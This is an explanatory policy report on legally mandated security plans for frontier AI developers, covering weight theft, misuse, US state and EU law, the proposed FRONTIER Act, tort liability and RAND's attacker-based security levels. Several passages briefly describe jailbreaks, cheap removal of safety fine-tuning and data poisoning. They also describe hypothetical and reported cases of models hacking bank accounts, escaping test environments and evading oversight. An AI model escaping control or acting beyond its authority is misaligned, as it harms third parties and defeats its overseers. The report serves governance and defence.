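# Mandatory security plans for frontier AI developers and liability for inadequate safeguards

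## What a security plan is and how the law can back it

A security plan states how a developer of the most capable AI models will protect those models from theft and prevent them from causing serious harm. Companies and statutes use various names for these plans, including "frontier AI framework" and "safety and security protocol", but this section calls them all security plans. Companies wrote the first ones voluntarily. Anthropic announced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI announced its Preparedness Framework that December. RAND (2024) describes such plans as matching a model's capabilities and risks to safety requirements that the company commits to meet. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) notes that California and New York enacted statutes in 2025 that require plans of this kind. The requirement applies to frontier developers,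 the handful of companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

### Model weights and safeguards

A model is a mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs, as y = 3x + 1 does on a very small scale. A frontier model contains a vast array of numbers that are learned in training rather than chosen by hand. Training begins with numbers picked more or less at random. A learning algorithm gives the model a piece of text, such as "The cat sat on a", compares the model's prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts the numbers to make the next prediction slightly better. After many repetitions, the numbers encode what the model can do. These numbers are called the model weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run and alter the model.

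Weights attract thieves because they are expensive to produce and cheap to use. RAND cites 2024 figures that include reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). The argument depends only on the large gap between training and running costs. To use stolen weights, a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture (the structure that organizes the weights). The architecture is hard to keep secret because an engineer can memorize it, and a thief may be able to infer it from the weights. The weights are more practical to guard because they fill terabytes and most people who work with a model never need to read them in full.

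Nobody can recall a stolen model, because the thief can copy the file and pass it on, and the developer cannot disable those copies remotely. By 2024, RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time had leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

A thief can also get around safeguards, which are measures that prevent a model from being stolen, being misused, or acting without authorization. Some safeguards operate on the developer's own servers: staff and software watch for suspicious requests, and the company checks the identity of certain users and can close accounts. A thief who runs the model elsewhere escapes all of these. Other safeguards are in the weights, where the developer has put them by fine-tuning, a further round of training that teaches the model, for example, to refuse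 requests for help with weapons. More fine-tuning can remove them. Ramakrishnan says this takes only modest technical skill and cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat, a model whose weights Meta had published, at little cost. Other researchers are trying to build safeguards that survive such tampering, but he judges that they have not succeeded so far and that it is unclear whether they ever will.

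Anyone who downloads openly published weights can do everything with them that a thief could. So for a model meant for publication, the main security decision is whether to publish it, and RAND sees no value in guarding particular copies afterwards. Some open releases may still be justified. Outside researchers often need the weights to study how a model works, and Ramakrishnan counts such research among the safety benefits of publishing them.

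### Theft, misuse and unauthorized action

A plan has to address three different failures.

An employee, a criminal group or a hostile state may steal a model's weights. A plan that would stop one of them may do nothing against another, so RAND grades protection in security levels.

A customer with ordinary access can misuse a model without breaking into anything. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a hypothetical company that releases a system without evaluating it carefully for misuse or fitting reasonably effective safeguards. Within months, a criminal uses the system to build a computer worm that he could not have built otherwise, and it does millions of dollars of damage. Safeguards reduce this risk but do not remove it, because customers can "jailbreak" a model by wording a request so that it slips past them, for instance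 by presenting the request as fiction. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 (quoted by Ramakrishnan) that the best-protected models now took longer and more sophisticated attacks to break for some kinds of request, but that it had found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

A model can take unauthorized action without anyone intending harm. In another hypothetical from van der Merwe and colleagues, a user asks a model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended. A failure like this can also happen before any customer has access, since developers run their most capable models inside the company to speed up their own research. The same 2024 article imagines a model that, during testing, writes a worm that escapes the test environment and spreads. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and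 hacked another company's database. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) adds that outside regulators cannot see models in internal use, which may have wider permissions than the public versions.

A security plan needs to treat theft of the model's weights, misuse by customers, and harm from a model used inside the company separately, because the controls for one often do nothing for the others. Securing the weights does not stop a paying customer from misusing the model, and closing customer accounts does not affect a model running inside the company. One failure can also lead to another. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without any of the misuse safeguards that depend on the developer's servers.

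### Four ways the law can back a plan

Van der Merwe and colleagues distinguish three legal ways to make developers reduce harm: rules that mandate safety practices in advance, penalties for breaking those rules, and payments to people who are harmed. It helps to separate mandates that only require a company to have a plan from those that also require the plan to be adequate.

Under a duty to publish, a developer must write a security plan and make it public, but it decides what the plan contains. Some versions also require the developer to follow the plan. Outsiders can then compare companies and criticize weak commitments, and the state needs little technical expertise to run such a system. RAND argues for this openness because a frontier developer's security affects people far outside the company. It says policymakers therefore need some shared understanding of what the developer's security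 measures achieve, which they cannot get if the company conducts the process entirely in private.

The law can require a security plan to meet a minimum standard. The standard might call for protection that would withstand a specified class of attacker, or safeguards that reduce a specified risk to a specified level. Someone then has to write the standard and revise it as models and attacks change.

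A regulator or prosecutor can enforce either duty through public penalties, meaning fines or, in egregious cases, criminal sanctions. They can seek these penalties before anyone has been harmed, for example when a developer fails to publish its plan or skips a test.

Compensation is money that a court orders the company to pay to an injured person who sues. It doesn't require a statute about AI, but someone must have been injured and be able to trace the injury to the company's conduct.

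A safety rule that a regulator enforces can also help victims prove their case in court. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that when a developer has violated a safety statute and the harm is the kind the statute was meant to prevent, a court will often treat the violation as strong or even conclusive evidence of carelessness. But courts typically regard compliance as necessary, not sufficient, for avoiding liability, unless a legislature has provided otherwise.

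A company can follow its security plan and still be exposed to theft and liability. Suppose a developer publishes a plan under which two managers must approve every export of weights from the computers where it trains its models, and an outside firm must test those computers every quarter. The developer does both without fail. But copies of the same weights also sit on the servers that answer customers' requests, which the plan does not mention, and an intruder takes them from there. A regulator would have nothing to penalize if the law required only that developers publish a plan and follow it, but could have objected to the gap before the theft if the law also set minimum requirements for the plan's substance. If someone later used the stolen model to cause injury, a court could ask whether a reasonably careful company would have protected those servers too, whatever its plan said.

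### Tort law in outline

The court in that example would be applying tort law. *Introduction to Tort Law* (Congressional Research Service, 2023) defines a tort as an act or omission that causes legally recognized harm to a person or property. Tort law sets out the remedies for that harm. In the United States it is mostly state law. Judges developed much of it case by case, though legislatures can change it by statute. The rules are similar across states but not identical, so the same failure could lead to different results in different places.

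In a negligence lawsuit, the plaintiff (the person suing) must ordinarily prove four elements: duty, breach, causation and damage. For example, a driver who looks at a phone and hits a pedestrian had a duty to use reasonable care toward people on the road, and breached it by looking at the phone. Causation requires both that the pedestrian would have escaped injury had the driver been watching, and that the carelessness led to the injury directly enough that the driver could reasonably have anticipated such a result. Damage is an injury that the law recognizes. Courts readily accept bodily injury and property damage, but are less willing to hear claims for purely economic losses such as lost revenue. A plaintiff who succeeds generally receives compensatory damages, a sum meant to make good the loss. For particularly egregious conduct, a court may add punitive damages.

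Those four elements make up a claim of negligence, which is liability for carelessness. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) describes negligence as a general duty to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable physical injuries. A defendant who took reasonable care owes nothing, even to someone badly hurt. The standard of care is the level of precaution a court requires.

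Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Courts apply it to activities they consider abnormally dangerous. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of a neighbor who blasts with dynamite and one who keeps a pet tiger.

Product liability makes commercial sellers liable for injuries caused by defective products. The defect may be in the product's design, its manufacture or the information that comes with it, and the plaintiff generally does not have to prove that the seller was careless. Lawyers often class product liability as strict liability, but van der Merwe and colleagues consider it a mixture, with some rules that closely resemble negligence and large differences between states.

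Of these, Ramakrishnan argues, only negligence clearly applies to AI developers at present. Whether product liability applies is uncertain because no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product. Even if it is, product liability would not cover everything in a security plan, because it applies to commercial sale or distribution, and a developer whose weights are stolen has not sold them. Law professor Ryan Calo told Axios, for *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful.

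### Who decides what is adequate, and when

Somebody has to judge whether a plan is good enough. That could be the developer or a regulator beforehand, or a court afterwards.

The developer knows its own systems best, and a law that only requires it to publish a plan leaves the judgment about security to the developer. But the developer does not bear all the consequences of that judgment. RAND points out that one security team's idiosyncratic view could matter far beyond its own organization. Kierans and colleagues observe that safety claims are checked largely by the companies themselves or by evaluators they hire, while competition rewards speed.

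A regulator can act before harm occurs. This matters most for the largest harms, since a company cannot pay more than it owns and the threat of a larger judgment does not deter it further. But companies hold much of the technical expertise, rules can fall behind the technology, and regulated firms may come to influence the regulator. A regulator must also judge how large the risks are while experts still disagree. A blog post from the Institute for Law & AI presents this as a reason to prefer liability, which does not require society to settle that disagreement in advance and gives companies a financial motive to use their own expertise.

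Courts have the advantage of judging a concrete case, and they can reject practices common to a whole industry. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 decision about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. The court found a breach of the duty of care, although going without a receiver was common practice, because one was cheap compared with the cargo lost without it. But judging after the fact often takes years and sometimes decades, and most viable claims settle before any judge has stated a rule that other companies could follow.

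Ramakrishnan warns that when a developer investigates the dangers of its models, it creates a record that a plaintiff's lawyer can use to prove the company knew about them. Fear of lawsuits thus gives companies a reason not to investigate, even though the public depends on them to discover the risks. He doubts that stricter liability would fix this, because evidence that a model can cause harm is even more damaging to a company that cannot defend itself by showing it took care. He defends negligence law as a backstop and calls for advance oversight by government or credibly neutral outside experts. Van der Merwe and colleagues also prefer regulation to tort law if they must choose, but Ramakrishnan co-wrote that article too, so it does not independently confirm his view.

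Few of these writers want one body to decide alone whether a plan is adequate, and courts already have a role wherever negligence law applies. It is harder for anyone drafting a statute to decide how far a regulator must defer to the developer, and a jury to the regulator. The drafter has to decide whether a regulator may fault a plan that the developer followed fully, and whether a jury may fault one that the regulator accepted.

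## What current laws and bills require a security plan to say

Three US states, California, New York and Illinois, have enacted laws that require security plans. Each law lists subjects that a plan must cover, including theft of model weights, but none sets a required level of protection. European Union law requires adequate cybersecurity but doesn't define "adequate". Congress had passed no AI law by mid-October 2026, though a House bill would direct a federal official to write minimum requirements for plans.

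California's law, SB 53, came first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) gives its effective date as January 1, 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December after negotiating an amendment with lawmakers, and signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaces the original article with one that closely follows California's law, so the version the legislature passed in June 2025 is superseded. Illinois' governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives the act's effective date as January 1, 2027, but the duty to have a plan begins a year later.

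### Which developers need a plan

All three states require a plan only from companies that meet both a computing test and a revenue test. A company meets the computing test if it has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations (single arithmetic steps on a chip). Later fine-tuning counts toward the total. A company meets the revenue test if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company that meets only the computing test must still publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents.

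Revenue is a rough guide to how much damage a stolen or misused model could do. The revenue test counts all of a corporate group's sales, so a small AI laboratory inside a large retailer would meet it. A startup that has raised and spent $2 billion on training but sells little would not, although its weights would be just as useful to a thief.

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the US House of Representatives on July 23, 2026, would close this gap by counting spending. It keeps the 10²⁶ threshold. A "large" developer would be one that, over the preceding 36 months, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development, including training, security and evaluation. A "very large" developer would have more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over the same period. The startup would need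 a plan under this bill. A company with $600 million in yearly revenue that had spent only $400 million on AI in three years would need one only under the state laws.

The bill would allow the Commerce Department to raise these thresholds but not to lower them. If training became much cheaper, a developer might build a dangerous model for less than $1 billion, and only Congress could require that developer to have a security plan. California's approach is more flexible because its Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definitions.

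The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, regardless of the company's revenue. Article 55 then places security duties on the model's provider. The Safety and Security chapter of the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can meet those duties.

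| Text | Status | Who it covers | Wording on security | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Law | More than 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Plan "describes how" the developer "approaches" practices to secure "unreleased model weights" | January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Law | Same as California | Plan "describes in detail how" the developer "handles" the same practices | January 1, 2027 |
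| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Same as California | Same as California | January 1, 2028 for the plan |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Law | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Provider must "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" | August 2, 2025 |
| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Voluntary code | Signatories that provide such models | Signatory must define a "Security Goal" and implement measures that meet it | After signing |
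| FRONTIER Act | Bill | More than 10²⁶ operations, $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Plan includes information on how the developer "carries out" cybersecurity for "nonpublic model weights" | One year after enactment, or 90 days after the developer qualifies if later |

### The subjects a plan must cover

The state laws' lists of what a plan must contain match almost word for word, and they cover theft, misuse and unauthorized action. Under each law, a developer must explain how it draws on outside standards, sets thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities, applies mitigations, and reviews those mitigations before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company. The plan must also cover the use of outside assessors, updates to the plan, the security of weights, the response to critical safety incidents, and internal governance.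 Finally, it must address risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents the company's oversight.

But the plan has to deal only with catastrophic risk. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database copy of the enacted text, defines that term narrowly. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The computer worm in van der Merwe and colleagues' hypothetical did millions of dollars of damage, which is far below the threshold.

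The definition might also exclude a worm that causes a billion dollars in damage, if a criminal directed the attack and the model only helped write the code. California's wording covers a cyberattack by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, but its list of weapons omits cyber weapons. New York and Illinois use the same wording. The FRONTIER Act adds cyber weapons to the list, so a plan under that bill would have to address customers who misuse a model this way.

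The definition of a critical safety incident creates a similar gap for theft. In all three states, unauthorized access to weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a developer's best model and nobody had yet been physically harmed, the theft alone would not meet this part of the definition. The plan's section on responding to critical safety incidents therefore need not cover thefts of weights that injure nobody, although a sensible developer would include them. The FRONTIER Act has no injury requirement.

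### Describing an approach and reaching a level

SB 53 requires a plan that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" weight security. It does not require the developer to name the attackers it has in mind, and it gives the state no ground for faulting a plan as too weak. One developer could write that it can keep out ordinary criminals but makes no attempt to resist a foreign intelligence service, while another could write that it has built its defenses to withstand that service. Both would have described an approach, although their protection would be several grades apart on RAND's scale.

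Other items on the list also leave the judgment to the developer. A plan must describe how the company approaches incorporating national and international standards, but the California law does not name any standard or set a minimum number to adopt. The company must also describe how it reviews the adequacy of its mitigations, and it decides what counts as adequate. This appears to be deliberate, since the legislature says in the law's opening findings that it intends to create "more transparency" and that safety will depend in part on developers taking due care.

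New York's wording is somewhat stricter. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the plan to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject. A company would have trouble meeting that requirement with a sentence about industry-leading controls. The state attorney general can seek a penalty from a developer that doesn't publish a compliant plan, so a vague one carries some legal risk. However, a plan that describes weak security in detail would still meet the requirement.

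An earlier New York State Senate print of the bill, S6953-A, went further than the amended law. It would have required "reasonable" administrative, technical and physical protections that appropriately reduced the risk of unauthorized access, "including by sophisticated actors". It would also have required developers to implement appropriate safeguards and barred them from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law contains none of this wording, which would have given courts a standard for judging a plan.

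Some New York legislators want to restore a minimum standard for plans. *Senate Bill S10456*, which Senator Gounardes introduced on May 15, 2026, would require an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to set minimum standards by July 1, 2028. The standards would have to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". The bill was still in committee in June. The RAISE Act already lets the office write rules to implement the law and mentions additional reporting and publication requirements, but it does not direct the office to set a security standard.

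### What the duty to follow the plan adds

Each state requires the developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its plan, which makes the plan's commitments legally binding. If a company's plan requires two managers to approve every export of weights, and an engineer exports them without that approval, the company has broken the law even if nothing leaks. In New York, the attorney general can seek a penalty for such a violation. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains a matching provision in the engrossed text that preceded the enacted one. California, New York and Illinois also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about whether the developer is following its plan.

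The duty encourages vague promises, because it is much harder to show that a company broke a promise of "appropriate access controls" than a promise to require two approvals. A careful company lawyer may therefore strike out the plan's most useful sentences. New York's requirement of detail encourages companies to be specific, as do customers and outside experts who criticize empty plans. The strength of these pressures will depend largely on how the attorney general interprets "in detail".

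A developer can also change the promises in its plan. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as enacted, requires it to review the plan at least once a year and to publish any materially changed version, with a justification, within 30 days of the change. California and New York have the same rule. None of these laws sets a standard for the justification. A company that finds two-person approval too slow may drop it, give speed as the reason, and use the weaker procedure for up to a month before the public learns of it.

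Outsiders may see little of the part on weight security. Developers may redact what they must to protect their cybersecurity, which is reasonable because a full account of the defenses would help an attacker. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as security permits, and keep the unredacted plan for five years. California does not require them to send that version to the state. The FRONTIER Act would require them to give it to the Commerce Department, so at least one outside body could read the passages most relevant to theft.

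### Which weights the duty covers

The three state laws require a plan to cover "unreleased" weights, and the FRONTIER Act requires it to cover "nonpublic" weights. Both terms exclude weights the developer has published for anyone to download.

The state laws are harder to apply to models that the public can use but not download, which include most leading commercial models. The laws require developers to describe how they secure "unreleased model weights" but do not define "unreleased". The phrase most naturally means weights that the developer has not handed out, so a commercial model's weights would remain covered after its launch. But the same laws require developers to publish a model's "release date", and there "release" means making the model available for customers to use. A developer could argue that its duty to describe weight security ends at that point.

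The argument is weak, in part because it would exempt the copies on customer-facing servers, which the intruder took in the earlier example. A drafter can remove the doubt by writing "nonpublic", as Obernolte's bill does, or by defining "unreleased" as not available for public download. A plan written under the current state laws should cover every copy that the public cannot download.

### Adequate cybersecurity in European law

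Article 55 of the AI Act requires a company to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, so the duty covers buildings and machines as well as the file of weights. A regulator can fault a developer whose defenses are inadequate, even if the developer has described them fully and followed its plan perfectly. None of the three state laws allows that. The duty has applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. For models that were on the European market before the duty began, developers have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

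"Adequate" is too vague to guide an engineer much, but the Code of Practice adds some detail. A company that signs the Safety and Security chapter agrees to write a plan, which the Code calls a Safety and Security Framework. It must also define a Security Goal that specifies the attackers its measures are meant to stop. These must include outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects, given what its models can do now and will probably be able to do later. The company must then meet the goal, using either the measures listed in an appendix or alternatives that achieve the same objectives.

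The Code thus requires a developer to decide which attackers a model must be protected from, a choice that California allows it to leave out. The answer can differ by model. A company could conclude that a moderately capable model needs protection from criminals and insiders but not from the best-equipped intelligence services, and it would have to defend that conclusion to the Commission.

A signatory's security commitment lasts until it publishes the model's weights for download or securely deletes them. The word "unreleased" in the American laws leaves that end point unclear. The commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights are already public. An attacker would gain little by stealing such a model, but developers and regulators may disagree about which of two models is more capable.

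### Proposals for a federal duty

The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to write, follow and publish a plan covering a list of subjects that resembles California's. The list alone would require no more than the state laws do, since the plan need only include information on how the developer carries out each task. But the bill would also require a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to issue regulations "establishing minimum requirements" for plans within 180 days of enactment, and to review them at least once a year. The regulations would have to address every subject on the list, including weight security.

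That phrase could mean that the Under Secretary sets minimum requirements for the document, such as naming the expected attackers, listing the company's controls and explaining how the company tests them. It could also mean that the regulations require protection that would hold against a given class of attacker. The bill does not specify which, and the US House sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* describes the rulemaking authority as "narrow". A company that objected to a demanding security rule would probably quote that word in court. If Congress wants a minimum level of security, it would be safer to write that into the bill.

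The bill also does not clearly require plans to follow the regulations. According to the summary, a developer's plan must conform to the minimum requirements. But section 4(a) of the July 22 print, which creates the duty to have a plan, does not mention the regulations, and its penalty applies to violations of that section itself. A court would probably read the provisions together, since the regulations would otherwise be pointless, but one added clause would remove the doubt.

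The timetable is also tight. If the Under Secretary issued the regulations on the last permitted day, existing large developers would have about six months before their plans were due. New offices often miss deadlines, and if this one did, developers might have to publish plans before the minimum requirements existed.

Under the bill, a licensed independent verification organization would judge whether very large developers' plans and practices achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a test of adequacy, but a strange one for security, because a very useful model could pass with weaker protection than a less useful model that posed the same danger. Other large developers would have an annual audit of whether they follow their plans, but no outside body would have to judge whether the plans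 were good enough.

Anthropic has been promoting a competing bill. Politico reported on October 16, 2026 that company representatives had shown a draft to members of Congress, according to a Reuters story carried by CNA, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. A spokesperson told Reuters that the draft would require developers to test frontier models, disclose their findings and obtain independent evaluations. The government could block a model only in narrow cases of imminent catastrophic risk. The story mentions no duty to secure weights and no size thresholds, so the draft can't be fully compared with the FRONTIER Act. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had done, but weaker than the House bill. Anthropic would be subject to whatever law Congress passes, so its draft deserves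 a close reading.

Voluntary commitments so far cover much of what a federal statute would. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is not legally enforceable, so a signatory that neglected its controls would not break any law by doing so.

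### A worked example

A hypothetical developer has annual revenue of $600 million and has spent $1.2 billion on AI over three years. It has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and offers it across the United States and the European Union.

The company is a large frontier developer under California law and has had to publish a plan since that law took effect. It must also send the state regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. From January 1, 2027, New York will require it to have a plan with the required detail, keep a disclosure statement on file with the state, and report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois will require a disclosure statement from the same date, and a plan and annual audit from January 1, 2028.

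In the EU, the developer's security obligations do not depend on its revenue. Its model was trained with well over the threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, so the developer must provide adequate cybersecurity whether or not it signs the Code of Practice. If it signs, it must also specify which kinds of attackers it intends to stop.

If Congress enacted the FRONTIER Act, the company would count as large, because its three-year revenue of $1.8 billion is far above the $50 million minimum and its AI spending is $200 million over the threshold. It would need a plan, an annual audit and a federal registration. It would not need an independent verification organization, because it falls far short of both figures for the top tier. The bill would also displace much of what the three states require.

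If the company's revenue fell to $450 million, it would no longer count as a large developer in any of the three states from the start of the next calendar year. State law would then no longer require it to have a plan, even if it kept the same models on its servers. European law would still apply, and so would the FRONTIER Act if it were in force, as long as the company's spending over the preceding 36 months stayed above $1 billion.

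### The position in December 2026

Congress went into the November midterm elections without having passed a federal AI law, as CNA reported in October. The FRONTIER Act will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. New York's S10456 faces a similar deadline because the legislature's two-year session ends with the year.

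A developer writing its plan in December 2026 therefore has to work from the state and European texts. The three state lists match closely, so one plan written to New York's standard of detail should also meet California's requirements now and Illinois's in 2028. A company that sells in Europe should also state which attackers it means to withstand and why it chose them, which no American law yet requires.

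## Choosing which attackers to defend against

Before listing any controls in a security plan, a developer has to decide what it is protecting, from whom, and by when. Good commercial practice may keep out an ordinary criminal, but keeping out a determined state may take a different building, specially designed chips and different hiring practices. These measures take years to put in place, so a company has to start on them before it needs them.

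### Five classes of attacker

RAND's 2024 report provides common terms for deciding which attackers to defend against. It sorts attackers into five classes by "operational capacity", meaning the people, time, money and access behind a single operation. It then defines a security level that should withstand each class. Each level includes every control from the levels below.

| Level | Attackers | Resources for one operation | Expected protection |
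|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Likely stops them |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Likely stops most |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with less money but real access | Likely stops them |
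| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups on standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources such as intercepted communications | Likely stops most |
| SL5 | The most capable states on top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | Could plausibly stop most |

SL2 leaves out insiders, whom RAND describes as one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. RAND groups insiders with criminal syndicates because defending against either takes a similar investment, although some of the controls differ.

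The same government can belong to two classes of attacker. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can run more than 100 standard operations a year, but they reserve their largest efforts for a handful of targets. A company choosing between SL4 and SL5 therefore has to estimate how badly a capable state would want its model.

### How firm the levels are

The levels are based on expert judgment. RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them staff at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights. These range from bribery and wiretaps to finding a forgotten copy on a poorly guarded server. RAND included an attack if it found a real case, if most of the experts who commented thought the attack was new but likely, or if several experts reported cases that never became public.

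The experts then rated the feasibility of each attack for each class of attacker from 1 (low) to 5 (high). RAND generally placed a control in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the attack that the control blocks. Eight attacks scored above 1 only for state-backed classes, so a company defending only against criminals and insiders could ignore them.

The scores describe one operation against an average technology company with only basic security, and an attack counts as successful if it brings the thief closer to the weights. RAND calls the results a rough "center of mass" of opinion and attaches no percentage to the word "likely" in its definitions. A score of 3 therefore does not mean a 60 percent chance of losing the weights. Repeated attempts also raise the chance that an attacker succeeds. If a defense stopped nine in ten operations of a certain kind, an attacker who mounted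 ten independent ones would have about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

The experts agreed far more about weaker attackers than about states. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Outsiders cannot check this claim, though it may well be true.

RAND says its lists of controls are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A company that claims "SL3" in its plan should therefore also name the attackers the plan is meant to stop, because two companies could interpret the label differently.

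### Know-how is harder to contain than a file

Attackers can gain from stealing or damaging more than a model's weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a nonprofit task force, also lists the research and software that would help a rival build a comparable model, the data that goes into a model, and the outputs that come from it. An attacker could poison the data to plant a hidden flaw, or use the outputs to train an imitation. The draft covers tampering and disruption as well as theft. It also treats a misaligned model as a possible insider that might sabotage research or copy itself outside the developer's systems, though it does not yet include controls designed for that threat.

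Research know-how is the hardest of these assets to contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a July 2026 RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, defines algorithmic insights as the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. For language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, algorithmic improvements halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months.

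Research ideas are harder to protect than model weights, which a company can keep on a few guarded servers with limits on how much data leaves them. The same training method may exist in code, a slide deck, chat messages and the memories of people who have since joined a competitor. Limiting outgoing data doesn't help either, because some of the most valuable ideas are short enough to explain in a conversation. One of the report's examples is the transformer's attention mechanism, part of the design behind today's language models.

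Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found 44 ways to obtain insights, including drawing out an employee in conversation, reading a screen over someone's shoulder and learning from former staff. Their experts judged several feasible even for amateurs, mostly because these methods depend on the defender's mistakes. The evidence is thinner than for weights because 20 experts contributed, half of them remotely, and they gave yes-or-no ratings that the researchers converted to a five-point scale.

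The report proposes five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, aimed at the same five classes of attacker. The levels rely mainly on compartments, so that no single person or device holds everything. At ISL2 a company shares sensitive research only with the teams that need it, and at ISL3 it formalizes the compartments. ISL4 adds cryptographic separation, restrictions on foreign travel and a duty to report certain relationships. At ISL5 nobody may work in two of the most sensitive compartments, all insight work happens at approved sites, and the company may need to house researchers there.

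A company need not protect its weights and its insights at the same level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that wants SL4 for its weights but only ISL2 for its insights, because it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. Stolen weights work immediately, whereas a stolen training method is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it. But someone who has those can use the method in every later model, so a company whose main rival is a well-funded state laboratory should hesitate before leaving its insights at ISL2. The security provisions in the state laws cover only weights, so they don't help a developer decide how well to protect its insights.

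### Matching the level to the model

A developer has to ask what a thief could do with a given model, which thieves would gain most, and how much they would spend to get it, because RAND's levels do not determine how much protection the model needs.

The choice of attackers to defend against should depend on who could make the most use of a model, as well as on how severe the harm could be. A model that helps amateurs make a biological weapon would be extremely dangerous in the hands of a terrorist group, but it might add little to a state that already has weapons scientists. The case for defending such a model against well-funded terrorists, and so for at least SL3, is very strong. A model that can do most of the work of AI research would be most useful to a state or a large company, which could afford to run it on thousands of chips. That points toward SL4 or SL5, even if the model refuses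 every question about weapons. Thiergart and colleagues accordingly treat a laboratory that is close to fully automating AI research as a primary use case for SL5.

Company policies set capability thresholds and attach security levels to them. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report, criticized an earlier Google DeepMind policy for requiring only SL2 for models that substantially increased someone's ability to cause mass casualties. Google DeepMind has since replaced that policy. The April 2026 version sets a "Security Level 2+" for misuse risks, according to an outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. This level adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. SL3 covers roughly the same attackers, though the label doesn't show whether the controls are as strong as RAND's.

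A threshold also needs a margin, because a thief can copy the weights before the developer has finished testing what the model can do. Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies security mitigations before a model reaches the relevant threshold. Other developers should do the same and state in their plans how early they will do it.

### Deciding before the model exists

A few months' margin is far too short for the higher levels. Suppose a secure data center takes three years to plan and build, and a company expects to start training a model there in late 2029. The company has to commit to the building in late 2026, before anyone has designed or tested the model.

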